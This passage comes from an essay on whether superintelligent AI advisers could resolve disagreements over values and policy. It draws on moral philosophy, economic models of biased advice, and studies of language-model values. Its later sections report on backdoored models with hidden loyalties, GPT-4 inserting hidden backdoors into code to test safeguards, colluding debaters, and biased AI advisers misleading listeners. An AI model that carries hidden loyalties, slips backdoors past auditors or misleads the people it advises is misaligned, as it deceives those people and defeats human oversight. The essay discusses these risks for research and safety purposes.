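An adviser that makes its forecasts in public would help create common knowledge, but it could not guarantee a common prior. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions keep disagreeing. But they may disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, which a superintelligent adviser could look for.

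Aumann's theorem concerns only probabilities. In the simple model of advice, agreement on probabilities would make p_i the same for everyone but leave u_i, how much each person wants each outcome, unchanged. Ann and Bob could agree that the policy has an even chance of working while one hopes it works and the other hopes it fails. A similar result for values would have to show that ideal reasoners who start out wanting different things end up wanting the same things.

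### An observer with no stake

In a 1952 paper, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, is consistent and impartial, and is otherwise a normal human being. If all such observers would react alike, each moral question has one answer, and a good enough adviser could report it.

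A superintelligent adviser might come close to this observer's knowledge and imagination, but intelligence doesn't guarantee impartiality, because someone can understand everyone's position perfectly and still favor their own. Firth avoided this problem by defining the observer as impartial. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected that even impartial observers might react differently if their upbringings differed.

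David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) argues that reason discovers facts and the means to our ends, but that only a desire or another passion can move us to act. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thought people share enough sympathy to agree about much of morality when they take a general point of view, so he and Firth might well agree about what an impartial observer would approve of. But on Hume's account, learning what the observer approves of does not by itself make anyone want it. A private water seller could know that the observer favored the new pipes and go on blocking them without making any mistake.

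### Would everyone's ideal self want the same things?

Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, replaced the impartial stranger with an improved version of each person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what you have reason to do depends on what you would want if you were fully informed and your desires were coherent. Your improved self advises you, taking your weaknesses into account. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith gives the example of someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, and who would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. The improved self would eat the apple. But if the actual person could resist the chocolate only through painful self-control, and the pain outweighed the extra pleasure, the improved self would advise eating the chocolate.

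Smith built on the work of the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what that person already cares about, could lead to it. Deliberation can change a great deal. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle that he thinks holds gin but that contains petrol. But Williams thought there were limits to what deliberation could change. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he become a soldier, and he hates everything about military life. If no new fact or act of imagination would change that, Williams would say Owen has no reason to enlist, however much it matters to his family.

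For Williams, the result of deliberation depends on its starting point. Smith claimed instead that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), David Sobel examined how much agreement this would take. Different tastes are not a problem, because people who prefer beer and people who prefer wine can agree that each should have what they like. Ideals are harder to reconcile, as Sobel shows with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he opposes cruelty and does not want to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are only tastes and also share the same ideals. Some disputes over gambling and drugs are about whether a preference is only a taste, since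 one side sees a taste that the law should leave alone and the other sees a way of life that nobody should want.

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once seemed deadlocked. Sobel replied that much of that agreement came from force, trickery, religious authority or a shared upbringing, and that the people with the most reason to object were often unable to. Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even such cases might not be enough, because his claim covers every possible rational being. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith never adequately answered Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. Smith's claim requires unanimity, so a single fully rational criminal with no desire to reform would refute it.

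Thirty years after the book, Smith calls his original argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith can't say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing what ideal reasoners want, which is what he was trying to establish.

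Smith now has a different argument that starts from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent reliably does what there is most reason to do, but other people can get in the way, and so can the agent's own later self. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all want everyone to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. A follower of Williams could accept that agents with these desires would get in each other's way less, and still deny that someone who lacks the desires has reasoned badly. Even if Smith is right, his ideal agents have to balance helping people against not interfering with them, and disputes over taxes for public schools are partly about that balance.

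### Parfit's hope and the coherent Caligula

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on moral agreement. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that belief in God had held back moral reasoning for most of history, and that non-religious ethics was still so young that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories (Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist) imply that the same acts are wrong. He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

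For policy, the theories would only need to agree about what to do, even if their explanations were incompatible. But such agreement is weaker evidence for moral truth than it may seem. Baumann compares it to the possibility of rival scientific theories fitting all the same evidence, which philosophers have often used to argue against believing that any of them is true.

Parfit's hope depends on his view of reasons. According to a review of *On What Matters* in The New York Review of Books, Parfit held that satisfying a desire is never in itself a reason to act. He thought reasons come from what the desired thing is like, so a desire can be mistaken even if it rests on no factual error. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, which Parfit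 thought irrational.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, rejects Parfit's premise. She thinks reasons come from a person's own values, so values that are fully informed and consistent cannot be mistaken. Her hardest case is an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to torture people, knows all the facts and never contradicts himself. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people. But she thinks such a person would be so unlike any human being that we should not rely on our feeling that he must be making a mistake. She also thinks everyone else would still have good reason to stop him.

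Street also defended the man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, she pointed out that his preferences might change at midnight, and he might start to regret the painful operation he had scheduled. His earlier and later selves would then have conflicting interests, and the conflict could persist even if he knew on Monday exactly how he would feel on Tuesday.

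If Parfit is right, a superintelligent adviser might be able to tell Caligula that his values are mistaken, but if Street is right, it could only tell him what follows from them. In either case, Caligula might not care what the adviser says.

### Acting only where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an approach that would not require everyone to converge on the same values. A superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. In harder cases, the AI would have to predict how Fred's values would change as he learned, reflected and argued with other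 people.

Yudkowsky expected these predictions to go wrong in several ways. Someone's future wishes might be unpredictable, which he called spread, or contradictory, which he called muddle. They might also be too distant from the person's present outlook to understand. The AI would act where many people's improved wishes agreed and few strongly opposed them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would not guess. Yudkowsky soon made the rules for weighing wishes optional. In a later clarification quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he still wrote that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and otherwise keep acceptable options open.

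Yudkowsky doubted that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, and he did not estimate how much people's improved wishes would have in common. Those wishes might overlap on preventing human extinction and on little else, which would not settle a dispute over the minimum wage. But even people who disagree about everything might agree to consult such an AI, because each side may expect it to prove them right. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who favored including the whole world's wishes because they expected everyone to accept Islam after enough reflection.

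Yudkowsky's AI would act on its conclusions, while an adviser can only report them. He set a stricter rule for people who try to help each other. If the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper must accept that person's decision.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them.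 Bostrom therefore left open whether it is irrational not to care what happens to you on future Tuesdays, and said only that it need not be unintelligent. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

If Bostrom is right, an adviser's intelligence alone is not a reason to trust its values. But his thesis is about all possible minds, and Yudkowsky's proposal is about human ones. Bostrom himself describes human minds as tightly clustered, with even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. Because people start out so similar, they might come to agree after long reflection, even if a mind built to count sand would never agree with them.

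### Why reasonable people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls considered why people who are not ideal reasoners, but are sincere, competent and willing to cooperate on fair terms, still disagree about how to live. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Their concepts are vague, and their life experience affects how they judge. Strong moral considerations often support both sides, and no society has room for every value.

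A superintelligent adviser could relieve some of these burdens. It could sort through conflicting evidence, and it might convey what other people's lives are like well enough to make up for differences in experience. It could also point out where two people are using a word like "fairness" in different senses. It would have more trouble settling how much weight each consideration should get, unless there are correct weights to discover, as Parfit might hope. Even with more knowledge, a society could not accommodate every value, since a town with one day of rest a week, for example, cannot hold it on both Friday and Sunday.

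Rawls thought that free people would go on disagreeing under any institutions they were likely to have, and he looked for fair terms on which they could live together anyway. He did not argue that perfect reasoners would disagree, so he and Firth could both be right.

### The same morality and the same house

Even if everyone came to accept the same morality, their interests could still conflict. Two families might want the same house, for example, and many moral codes allow both to bid for it without determining who should have it.

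People can share a desire in two senses, which Sobel explains with a cake. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice, we want the same outcome and have no conflict. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we have the same kind of desire but can't both satisfy it. Smith had in mind the second kind of agreement, in which people's desires match when each person describes them from their own point of view. If all rational people wanted only their own pleasure, their desires would match perfectly in this sense, yet they could still fight over everything.

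A shared morality prevents the conflict only if it determines who should get the house and both families care enough to comply. Suppose both agree that it should go to the family whose disabled child needs a ground-floor bedroom, but the other family is richer and could outbid them. The richer family would gain 10 from having the house and lose 4 from discomfort at acting unfairly, so it would still be 6 better off taking the house. An adviser that explained the ethics again would only repeat what both families already believed. Similarly, the water workers in Fukuyama's city could sincerely agree that poor households deserve clean water and still go on strike to save their jobs.

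Yudkowsky's essay includes a character called Dennis, who thinks it's only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky responds by deleting the speaker's name from any advice about what a superintelligence should do, so that nobody can recommend themselves. This rule works for someone who offers advice as a neutral third party, but Dennis has no reason to accept it unless he already cares about being impartial.

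### Do philosophers agree?

If careful reasoning brought people to the same values, moral philosophers should have moved further toward agreement than most people. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about 1,800 philosophers which approach to ethics they accepted or leaned toward. About 32% chose deontology, which centers on duties and rights, 31% chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% chose virtue ethics, which centers on good character. About 62% leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, so many of them think ethical questions have true answers but disagree about what those answers are.

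The philosophers agreed more about particular cases. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. About 82% considered first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, though Brands offered abortion as a dispute that no intelligence could settle. This may mean people can agree about what to do without agreeing on a theory, as Parfit hoped. The agreement may also reflect who becomes a philosopher, since academics tend to be more liberal and less religious than the public. Philosophers are also far from ideal reasoners, so their disagreements do not show that ideal reasoners would disagree.

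### Do AI models become more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a kind of convergence among AI systems. They gave 23 language models a long series of choices between two outcomes, from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then estimated the utility of each outcome to each model, using a formula that allows for inconsistent answers:

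P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The larger the gap between two outcomes' average utilities relative to this variation, the more reliably the model picks the one with the higher average.

Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had more similar utilities. Most of the models also clustered together politically when Mazeika and colleagues tested them on 150 American policy proposals. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became alike because developers train them on overlapping data. Random error could also explain part of the similarity. The more capable models contradicted themselves less, and two sets of answers with less random error will look more similar even if the underlying preferences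 are no closer. Either explanation would weaken the evidence that greater intelligence leads to particular values.

The values that models converge on may still be bad. Answers from GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios it wasn't trained on. Values that developers can change like this look more like a product of training than a conclusion that any intelligent system would reach.

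Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and found that larger models' results varied less from the overall trend. The paper suggests that larger models may be approaching a shared moral outlook or may just be more consistent. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models of different sizes within three families and found no systematic link between size and willingness to accept limits on rights. It did not test whether the families grew more alike, but it gives no sign that greater size moves models toward a particular view of rights.

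*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the training-data explanation more directly, using taste in films. In all four model families it tested, larger models leaned more toward critically acclaimed films. In OpenAI's and Mistral's models, the preference for obscure acclaimed films grew with size while the preference for well-known films stayed flat, as one would expect if larger models had simply absorbed more about films that few people discuss. In the other families, both preferences grew at similar rates, which better coverage of obscure films cannot explain.

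Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are supposed to represent human preferences. Those built on Meta's Llama favored agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, while those built on Google's Gemma favored communion, or connection with others. The difference remained even when both were trained on the same human preferences in the same way, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the original Llama and Gemma models. A model's starting point can therefore affect the values it ends up with, even when later training is identical, much as Williams thought was true of people.

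These measurements also assume that a model has one stable set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences and values shifted substantially with the context in which people used them, far more than with changes such as paraphrasing the question. Two models that agree in a laboratory may therefore disagree when one advises a union and the other advises an employer.

If shared data does explain the similarity, this may be partly because the data under-represents some languages and cultures, as research reviewed in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) suggests. A better experiment would train models separately on the writings of very different cultures, then test whether their values converged as the models became more capable. This would be an AI version of the historical evidence Sobel wanted.

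## Can an adviser with different interests be believed?

A far more intelligent adviser may have different goals from the people it advises, because its training gave it different values or because it works for someone else. Those people then have to decide how much of its advice to believe. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with models in which the adviser knows everything relevant and the listener reasons perfectly. Both assumptions are unrealistic for humans, but the first fits a superintelligent adviser well.

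In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied what is now called cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check. They showed that a biased adviser in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. A city council's decision can illustrate a simple case of the model, which Jiang (2025) works through in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides.

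Suppose the council is choosing the size of a new water plant, on a scale from 0 for the smallest design to 1 for the largest. The ideal size for the city, *s*, could be anywhere on the scale, and the council considers every value equally likely. An adviser knows *s* exactly but works for the construction firm and wants a plant that is larger than ideal by an amount *b*. If the council builds a plant of size *a*, the two sides' losses are:

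Council: (a − s)²

Adviser: (a − s − b)²

Squaring the errors makes large ones count much more than small ones. Economists call *b* the adviser's bias. It is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the listener would want if fully informed.

### Why only vague advice survives

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the ideal size is 0.5, so the adviser wants 0.6. If the council believed every figure it heard, the adviser would report 0.6 and get its way. A council that expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the adviser would report 0.7 instead. However much the council discounts, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate a little more, so the council cannot trust any exact figure.

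Vague messages work better because they make exaggeration risky. Suppose the adviser says only "small" or "large", and the council takes "small" to mean that *s* is below 0.3 and "large" to mean that it is above. The council builds for the middle of the range, so it chooses 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". If the ideal size is 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3. It tells the truth, because the plant will then be 0.15 smaller than it wants, whereas a lie would make the plant 0.35 too large. If the ideal size is 0.4, the adviser wants 0.5, and "large" is both true and better for the firm. At exactly 0.3 the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both plants. The dividing line has to fall where the adviser is indifferent like this, or the adviser would lie for some values of *s* near it.

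With more messages, the adviser must be indifferent at every cut-off. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the cut-offs, this condition gives:

c_{i+1} − c_i = (c_i − c_{i−1}) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The advice is most precise at the low end of the scale, where the adviser is recommending a smaller plant than its employer would like to sell. If the lowest range has width *d*, the widths of all *N* ranges add up to N*d* + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1, the length of the scale. Since *d* must be greater than zero, the adviser can use *N* different messages only if:

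2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.1, two messages bring the left side to 0.4, but three would bring it to 1.2. The council's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which gives these results:

| Bias | Most messages possible | Council's expected loss | Reduction compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
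| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |

If the adviser sends the same message in every case, the council learns nothing from it and builds a plant of size 0.5. This happens whenever the bias is 0.25 or more, because wherever the council drew the line between "small" and "large", an adviser who knew that the council's best size was just below the line would say "large".

These are the best results the council can hope for. There is always another possible outcome in which the council ignores the adviser, who therefore has no reason to say anything useful (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, from a game theory course at MIT). Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof, but they repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

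People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), advisers conveyed less when their interests were further from the listener's, and average payoffs were close to those in the most informative outcome. But the advisers consistently revealed more than the theory predicts. Some of this may be ordinary human honesty, which a listener could not count on in an AI system.

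### More knowledge can make the advice worse

The adviser in this model already knows the answer, so only a smaller bias, not greater intelligence, would make its advice more useful.

Greater knowledge can even do harm. Wolitzky points out that an adviser may be completely honest if it can distinguish only a few cases, because it then has no small lies to tell. Suppose the adviser with a bias of 0.1 knew only which quarter of the scale contained the ideal size. The council would build a plant of the size at the middle of the quarter the adviser named, which would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875. An adviser who knew that the answer was in the lowest quarter would want a plant of about 0.225. Telling the truth would get it a plant 0.1 too small, while the smallest possible lie, naming the next quarter, would get it one 0.15 too large. The truth is also its best choice in the other quarters,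 so the adviser would always be honest. The council's expected loss would be 0.005, about a sixth of its loss with the adviser who knows everything. A council might therefore benefit from limiting what a biased adviser studies, though it would be hard to keep a superintelligent one from working out the rest.

A longer conversation helps only slightly. In a scheme by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, which Wolitzky describes, the adviser first says whether the ideal size is above or below 0.2. If it is above, a public lottery gives the adviser a 5/9 chance of also saying whether it is above or below 0.4. An adviser who exaggerates at the first step may lose the lottery and end up with a plant of 0.6, far larger than it wanted. This risk discourages exaggeration, but it reduces the council's expected loss from 0.031 to just 0.030. At this level of bias, a neutral mediator who passed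 messages between them could do no better.

The council would gain much more by letting the adviser choose the size. The plant would always be 0.1 too large, for a loss of 0.01, and a rule against plants larger than 0.9 would reduce the expected loss to about 0.009. In this example, the council loses more from its justified distrust than it would from the bias itself. So a listener who knows that an expert's bias is small has a reason to let the expert decide rather than only advise.

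### The prosecutor and the judge

An adviser who never lies can still influence a listener by choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction every time, decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results fully and honestly.

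With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

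The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100, and with the investigation the judge is still right in 70, correctly convicting 30 defendants and correctly acquitting 40. The prosecutor even benefits from the law against concealing results. Without that law, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore this and acquit them all.

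Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to studies that a lobbying group might fund to influence a well-meaning politician. The construction firm, for example, could pay for a trial that every sound water system and many faulty ones would pass. A more intelligent adviser would be better at designing such trials. In contrast to earlier work on strategic communication, Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that an adviser whose interests are closer to the decision-maker's can sometimes reveal less.

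The prosecutor's advantage comes from choosing the investigation, so it would disappear if the judge could choose instead. People who can ask a superintelligent adviser anything are better off than this judge, as long as they know what to ask and can rely on the answers.

### Evidence that the listener can check

If an adviser can stay silent but cannot fake evidence, its own interests may force it to reveal everything. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed this in 1981, and economists call it unraveling. Suppose suppliers know the quality of their pumps on a scale from 0 to 100 and can either show the council a certified test result or say nothing. If the council assumed that the silent suppliers' pumps averaged 50, every supplier with a better score would publish it. The remaining silent suppliers would then average about 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until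 only the worst supplier has no reason to publish, and the council learns every score even though no supplier shares its interests.

Unraveling depends on the listener being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. Players with good information disclosed it, and those with bad information withheld it. Many listeners were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

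The listener must also know that the adviser has the evidence. A human supplier who ran a test and disliked the result can plausibly say that nobody has run it yet. A superintelligent adviser could seldom claim ignorance so plausibly, so the listener would learn more from its silence. This is one way greater intelligence could make a biased adviser more useful.

However, many of the claims that matter in policy disputes can't be certified. The council can check a pump's test score but not a forecast of the city's water use in 2050. Even good evidence is little help to a listener who can't understand it. And if testing is optional, suppliers can avoid bad results by not running the test.

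### Setting advisers against each other

In theory, a council can learn the whole truth from two biased advisers who both know it. It asks them separately and, if their answers differ, builds a plant that both would hate. Each adviser then has a reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to. Wolitzky doubts this would work reliably in practice. A single honest mistake would trigger the punishment, and the council would build the hated plant only if it took the disagreement as a sign that the ideal size was extreme. Two advisers who both wanted a larger plant might also agree on the same lie.

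In 2002, Marco Battaglini found a more reliable method for decisions with more than one part. Suppose the council has to decide how much to spend on pipes and how much on a treatment plant. A pipe maker would exaggerate the need for pipes but has no stake in the plant, and the reverse is true of a plant builder. The council can ask each firm about the other's product, since neither gains by lying about it.

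A fixed budget would upset this arrangement, because the pipe maker would understate the treatment plant's needs to leave more money for pipes. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that limits on the possible combinations can make complete honesty impossible. Since most public spending competes with other spending, Battaglini's method probably works less often than his theorem might suggest.

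In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) studied decisions along a single scale and looked for results that would hold even if advisers sometimes misread the facts. Lu found that a listener with several advisers still learns only the range in which the truth lies, as with one adviser, and does best by consulting advisers with small and opposite biases. Krishna and Morgan (2001) had found that hearing a second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction, but always helps when their biases are opposite. In a policy dispute, this favors hearing the union's adviser and the employer's over hearing two employers' advisers.

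*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to AI. In its example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system aims to help the patient but also favors its sponsor's drugs. Because each drug has only one maker, a gain in sales for one company is a loss for the others. These biases therefore cancel out when the systems' aims are averaged, and the average exactly matches the doctor's aims even though no single system's aims do.

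Competition can then help the doctor as much as a perfectly aligned adviser would. Suppose any one of the systems could lead the doctor to the best treatment by being fully honest. If none would gain by switching to full honesty, each is already doing at least as well by its own aims as it would if patients always got the best treatment. The doctor's aim is the average of theirs, so the doctor is also doing at least that well and is therefore already choosing the best treatments.

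The argument holds only if every relevant interest has a system of its own. If all the companies would rather sell a drug than see a patient take up exercise, averaging their aims won't remove that shared bias. Collina and colleagues also assume that each company commits to rules for how its AI will behave. In the main version of their model, the doctor knows these rules and responds perfectly. In another version, the doctor tries all the systems and then uses only the best one, and the companies compete to be chosen.

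Collina and colleagues tested the premise about averages by giving a language model a prompt that stood for a user's values and having it judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then rephrased the prompt to make 100 imperfect copies, which judged the same scenarios. The best weighted average of the copies' judgments was substantially closer to the user's judgments than those of the best single copy. They found the same with real people's answers to opinion polls. In simulations of the competition, users did at least as well as the theory predicted, though the competitors were simplified players, not real companies.

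### Track records and shared interests

A listener who consults the same adviser many times can check its earlier claims, so an adviser that values its reputation may stay honest even where it could profit from a lie. But the adviser's owner might risk the public's trust for a lie that gained more than that trust is worth. A long record of honest forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the adviser will be honest on the few questions where its owner has the most at stake. A superintelligent adviser would also be better than a human one at predicting which lies people would catch.

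Advisers with less bias convey more information, so it helps to find one who shares one's interests. But it is hard to know which adviser does, and even a suspicion of bias makes advice less informative. Jiang describes a 2003 model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which stock analysts may or may not have a reason to talk up a company. Investors can believe bad news, because a biased analyst would be reluctant to give it, but they can't fully believe good news, even from an honest analyst.

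An adviser available to everyone also has to speak to listeners with different interests. Wolitzky notes that speaking in public can make an adviser more believable. Suppose the adviser wants a larger plant than the council does but a smaller one than the builders do. Exaggerating the need for the plant would help persuade the council but encourage the builders to want too much, so the temptations to exaggerate to one and understate to the other may cancel out. But private advice is sometimes better. An adviser who shares the households' interests and opposes the water sellers' could be frank with the households in private, but in public it might have a reason to mislead the sellers and so lose everyone's trust.

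In a political dispute, each side could choose an adviser that shared its interests. Each would then believe its own adviser and distrust the other's, so the two sides might go on disagreeing about the facts.

### AI advisers that rival factions build or audit

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate its maker, OpenAI. If ChatGPT recommended a rule that strongly favored the company, the user would have good reason to doubt the advice, however intelligent the system was. In terms of the cheap-talk model, the user doesn't know the size of the bias, and the company's stake in this question may be very large.

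Shulman proposes that rival factions build AI advisers themselves, or have people they trust help train and audit them. Computer scientists on the left and on the right could each train a model to make accurate forecasts. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it actually predicts. If the methods work, Shulman expects everyone's models to give the same answers. He compares this to the way scientists of many religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions have incompatible creation stories. Someone who can't follow the science can still be impressed that rivals reached the same conclusion.

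Agreement among advisers would most convince a faction when the conclusion was one it didn't want to hear. Shulman suggests that conservatives might accept an unexpected truth more readily from Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, than from an AI they associate with their opponents, and that ChatGPT could likewise persuade progressives. A faction's own AI has little reason to invent bad news for that faction, just as the construction firm's adviser has little reason to say "small" falsely.

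However, rival models can also agree because they share a mistake. Overlapping training data can make systems from different companies alike, as Mazeika and colleagues suspected of the models they studied. Scientists who agree about the dinosaurs can check their conclusion against the rocks. Factions would similarly need to test their models on events that were in neither model's training data.

Shulman also sees serious obstacles to joint auditing. A country or company with a large lead in AI may refuse to hand over its model, because the model is its main bargaining advantage, and those behind it can't build an equally capable model for comparison. Most voters couldn't interpret hundreds of gigabytes of model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, so they would have to trust the auditors. But the public often fails to recognize even a strong scientific consensus.

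Auditors may also miss a hidden loyalty. Developers can train a model to behave normally until it meets a special word or signal, and then to serve someone else. Shulman points out that Russia and China cannot find every weakness in Windows by inspecting it, and that people have deliberately put vulnerabilities into software whose code anyone can read. Even sharing a model's full training data and history might not rule out such a backdoor, although a longer record gives a dishonest developer more chances to make a mistake. Shulman wants governments to fund research on detecting hidden loyalties, and they need that research anyway if armies are going to use AI.

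### Checking claims beyond one's understanding

Auditing is hardest when the adviser understands far more than any auditor. But checking an argument can be easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof or a solved crossword. Shulman suggests that a country with weaker AI could use its own models to cross-examine a rival's stronger one. The stronger model would have to show its evidence, stay consistent across its answers and follow rules such as announcing what an experiment will test before running it.

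People could test these rules by training a strong model to deceive and seeing whether any lies get through. Shulman describes an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 try to write programs with hidden backdoors. The safeguards they tried caught some of the backdoors but not all. If a set of rules stopped even a superintelligent liar, the public could rely on those rules without knowing the adviser's motives. This work is part of scalable oversight, the wider effort to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

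Collina and colleagues describe one proposed method, AI debate, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, each trying only to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system presents an argument with a million steps, too many for the judge to read. Its opponent says which half contains an error, then which half of that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

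Debate needs two systems that don't collude, and a question that breaks down into steps a person can judge. Even then, a dishonest system might build an argument so tangled that its honest opponent could detect that the conclusion was false but couldn't find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024 and 2025) have studied which kinds of problem let an honest system win with limited computing when the judge consults people only a limited number of times.

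Many policy questions may not break down in this way. A forecast of how a new tax will affect a city over twenty years might depend on thousands of weak clues, none of them false, and the two systems might differ only in how they weigh them. A judge who could not tell which weighting was better would have to rely on the systems' records with similar forecasts, and would learn whether this one was right only after the twenty years.

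## Do voters and rulers act on good advice?

Even advice that everyone could trust would affect policy only if people with power acted on it. Carl Shulman argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that they often would, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. He estimated that the pandemic did more than $10 trillion in damage and thought credible AI advisers could have prevented much of it.

Shulman says public health researchers knew years before the outbreak that a pandemic like the 1918 flu could happen again and that a coronavirus might cause it. He thinks the yearly risk justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year, or even $100 billion, on prevention. In his view, that money could have paid for monitoring networks that would have identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

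Local officials there may have played down the outbreak because bad news could hurt their careers. With a credible AI adviser, an official could have reported the danger and cited the AI's recommendation if anyone complained. China's leaders, with AI advisers of their own, could have worked out from patchy reports what was happening and how badly it might harm the country.

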